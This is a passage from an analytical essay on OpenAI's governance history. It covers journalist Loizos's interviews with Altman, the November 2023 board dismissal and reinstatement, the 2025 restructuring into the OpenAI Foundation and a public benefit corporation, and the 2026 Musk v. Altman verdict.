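Loizos missed her clearest opportunity when Altman himself brought up the "weirdness" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and she didn't ask what was weird about it. Part of the answer concerned AGI. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft gained those rights only in the 2025 restructuring. Luciano-Adams reported that one of Musk's lawyers instead dated the change to the 2023 agreement. If the lawyer was right, OpenAI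 was giving up one of its main protections against Microsoft in the same month as the interview.

The next question after "lights out", which McKenzie attributed to Loizos, was how far away AGI was. She said that Alfred Lin, probably the partner at Sequoia Capital, had told her to ask it. Sequoia owned shares in OpenAI. Altman replied that AGI's arrival would be blurrier than people thought and that the safest course was for it to begin soon and unfold slowly, but nobody asked who at OpenAI could stop a release if he was wrong.

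Loizos seems to have left these gaps mainly out of regard for what Altman was willing to discuss. Her closeness to investors is a poor explanation, because the investors in the room had good reason to care about the size of the caps and Microsoft's place first in line. Some venture firms were then trying to buy OpenAI shares from its employees. Holding back is hard to avoid in a live interview, where the guest can decline to answer and the audience is waiting to ask questions. Kahn had documents and former employees to draw on, and his article two weeks later supplied many of the figures that Altman had not.

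## The November 2023 board crisis and what followed

The OpenAI nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, ten months after his second interview with Loizos. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Robison reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023). He had his job back by late the following Tuesday.

### Five days in November

The board had shrunk to six members. Three directors, including Reid Hoffman, had left earlier in the year, and the others could not agree on replacements, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The three outside directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority required four votes, so the board could act without Altman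 and Brockman only if the other four all agreed.

The directors moved quickly to dismiss Altman because they expected him to fight, and they planned little for what would come next. Brockman resigned in solidarity. Mira Murati became interim chief executive and joined the campaign to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft announced a new research division for Altman and Brockman to run. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two men returned. Sutskever, who by some accounts had led the dismissal, had apologised and wanted Altman back too.

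Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign. The board held out for a few days and got somewhat better terms. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The departing directors had a say in choosing new ones. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, and the new board promised an independent investigation. Microsoft got an observer, who could attend meetings but not vote.

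### Why the dismissal failed

Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the right to dismiss Altman. Confino explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023) that the board did not have to ask Microsoft or anyone else. Microsoft's veto over major decisions evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive.

The directors had legal control of OpenAI, but much of its value lay in people who could leave, so executives and investors without a vote had plenty of influence. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* that Murati and two other senior executives were pressing the board to resign, while Microsoft's Nadella led the talks between the two sides. Within two days of Altman's dismissal, the directors had agreed in principle to step down.

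In theory, the board could also threaten to let OpenAI collapse. Employees wrote in their letter that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that the company's destruction could be "consistent with" its mission, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. This account comes from the board's opponents, but the idea fits the warning that investors had signed in 2019. The threat was weak in November 2023 because many of the staff would presumably have followed Altman to Microsoft, where they could have continued much the same work with no nonprofit board above them.

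The directors also never properly explained why they dismissed Altman. Sutskever told staff the dismissal was necessary to ensure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, which some took to mean Altman was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told them the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices and was "a breakdown in communication". Shear also denied that any specific disagreement about safety had caused it.

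Toner gave a fuller account six months later. One of her complaints was that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If she is right, Altman had not told the board that ChatGPT was coming, though he told Loizos's audience in January 2023 that outsiders checked OpenAI's systems before release.

### Investors' money or safe AI

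Mathews wrote in Fortune that Khosla Ventures' whole stake in OpenAI had been at risk, and that venture capitalists' shares could easily have become worthless if Altman had not returned. The danger was real, but it came mostly from the employees' threat to leave, which served the investors' own goal of bringing Altman back.

The technology newsletter Platformer treated the crisis as a test of a board set up to put safety before money. Its article *OpenAI's alignment problem* argues that most people will never care how much OpenAI was worth, only what it built and how it used it. It says the board's job was "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money in favor of safe AI development". It also describes a real conflict of interest, because Altman was trying to raise billions for a separate company to make AI chips, which might speed up the technology that OpenAI's board was supposed to handle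 cautiously. But it concludes that the directors "overplayed" their hand and failed as stewards of the institution.

Besides arguing about money, Khosla published an opinion article that November, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, with a subtitle that blamed "misplaced concern about existential risk" for holding back human potential. He and Platformer both linked the dismissal to fear of dangerous AI, but disagreed about whether that fear was reasonable.

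The evidence that a particular safety dispute caused the dismissal is weak, given what Lightcap and Shear said. The board's complaint about candour still matters for safety, because directors cannot judge whether a system is ready for release if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them. On that reading, Platformer's account better describes the board's purpose, while Mathews's better explains why the board lost.

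No comment by Loizos on the crisis can be traced, so there is no basis for placing her on either side. Kyle Wiggers wrote TechCrunch's news report of the dismissal. The podcast episode Loizos and Gove released the next day, November 18, was her interview with two investors joining the venture firm Defy. The next episode listed, on December 9, was about cryptocurrency and AI. On October 21, four weeks before the dismissal, she had interviewed the investor Keith Rabois about his holdings, including OpenAI. The StrictlyVC newsletter covered the aftermath in early 2024, with headlines about Musk's lawsuit and Altman's return to the board, but the headlines, collected by Luke Insider, are unsigned and do not reveal her opinion.

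### More money under the same board

The investigation ended in March 2024 without finding wrongdoing, and Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. Investors still had no seat. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, noted that the new directors had no strong known ties to Altman, but no known technical understanding of AI or opinions about its safety either.

The crisis did little lasting harm to OpenAI's valuation. A sale of existing shares valued the company at $80 billion in early 2024, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The October 2024 funding round valued it at $157 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That was above the $100 billion valuation at which Khosla Ventures' stake, if undiluted, would have reached its profit cap. Many executives had left by then, but Khosla said the turnover did not worry him and that he supported Altman. Loizos interviewed him at TechCrunch's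 Disrupt conference around this time, and Loizos and Gove released the conversation as "Vinod Khosla Is Optimistic about AI despite the Risks".

By spring 2025, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. Investors who had no vote on the board could still attach conditions to their funding. Recent investors could pull back tens of billions of dollars, including money from the Japanese investor SoftBank, if OpenAI did not change its structure, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

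When OpenAI announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, Altman said that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025). Within two days, SoftBank nevertheless reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). This supports the April open letter's point that simpler shares did not require ending the nonprofit's control, since at least one very large investor would still pay.

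Judging by its episode titles, Loizos's podcast did not cover the reversal. None of the 20 episodes StrictlyVC released between late February and the start of July 2025 has OpenAI in its title. The episode of May 6, the day after OpenAI's announcement, was about a former CIA officer who funds European defence companies.

### What the nonprofit gave up and kept

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose investors all hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, which implies a total valuation of about $500 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

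Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion. Under the January 2023 terms, its total return would have been capped at about $110 billion after one annual increase. The stake was in shares, whose price could fall, but by then the cap would have mattered a good deal.

The OpenAI Foundation had exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for a fixed 26% share of the whole. Schizer, a witness for Musk, gave figures for the 2023 terms that allow a rough comparison of the two arrangements, if the 26% is not diluted.

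| Total paid out over OpenAI's lifetime | Nonprofit's part under the 2023 terms | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The new terms are better for the OpenAI Foundation if OpenAI pays out less than about $363 billion in total, and worse if it pays out more. The actual threshold is higher, because Microsoft's cap was due to grow and OpenAI sold further stakes after January 2023. Either way, the foundation gained in the outcomes that investors ordinarily plan for and gave up a great deal in the "light cone" outcome that Altman described to Loizos in 2019.

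In return, the OpenAI Foundation did get a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the company issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would value it at $5 trillion. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" in that case but doesn't say how much, so it is impossible to work out how much of the old claim the warrant replaces.

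The nonprofit kept much more of its control. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security, and the OpenAI Foundation can stop the release of a model. The campaigners still thought the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had opposed that proposal, called the outcome a "poignant loss" in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, though he thought the proposal would have been a "flagrant misappropriation".

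Directors would probably find it easier to stop a release than to dismiss a popular chief executive. Employees may accept a delay to one model more readily than the loss of their boss, and directors can cite written commitments to two attorneys general. But a delay could cost the company billions of dollars, and most of the people who would have to order it sit on both the company's board and the OpenAI Foundation's. At first, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was to be the only director who sat on just the Foundation's board, with a second to follow within a year. Of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo still has a seat. The board has since gained Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, which partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint about expertise.

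In the autumn of 2025, Loizos interviewed two people with a direct interest in these events. She spoke to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, on stage at a festival in Toronto. Loizos and Gove list the video generator Sora, copyright and the building of computing infrastructure among the subjects of that interview. At that year's Disrupt, Loizos interviewed Khosla about how to soften the impact of AGI and which businesses it might create. The podcast's summaries of the two interviews do not mention the restructuring, but they are too short to show that it wasn't discussed.

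### Microsoft, Musk and a stock market listing

OpenAI and Microsoft revised their terms again in April 2026, ending their two exclusive arrangements. This let OpenAI partner with Microsoft's cloud computing rivals on similar terms.

The trial in *Musk v. Altman* opened in Oakland the same month, with $150 billion in claimed damages, according to The Next Web's *Musk v. Altman goes to trial in Oakland*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor of his own AI company. On May 18 the nine jurors sided with OpenAI in less than two hours, KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The judge dismissed the claims, which left the restructuring in place.

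In 2026, as OpenAI prepared to list on the stock market, Loizos interviewed Glen Anderson, who runs a firm that trades shares in private companies, about how buyers were pricing OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX before they went public. This is her most direct traceable coverage of OpenAI as an investment since the crisis. That year she and Gove also spoke with Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who campaigns on AI safety, about who should control increasingly powerful systems, but their conversation was prompted by a clash between Anthropic and the US government.

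A listing would give early investors an easy way to sell. Under the present rules, the buyers would own part of OpenAI but could not elect any of its directors.
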